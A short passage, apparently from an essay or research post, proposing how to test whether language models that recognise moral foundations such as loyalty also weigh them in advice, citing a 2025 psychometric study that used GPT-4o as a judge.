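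To find out whether recognition predicts any of these abilities, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) has a design that would suit the second kind. Models give advice on dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judges whether the advice supports an action that fits a particular foundation. Its judgements agreed with those of human judges 88% of the time. With a few dozen models, researchers could check whether those that recognise loyalty well also give it due weight in their advice. They would have to control for general ability, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests, which could make two largely unrelated skills appear correlated.
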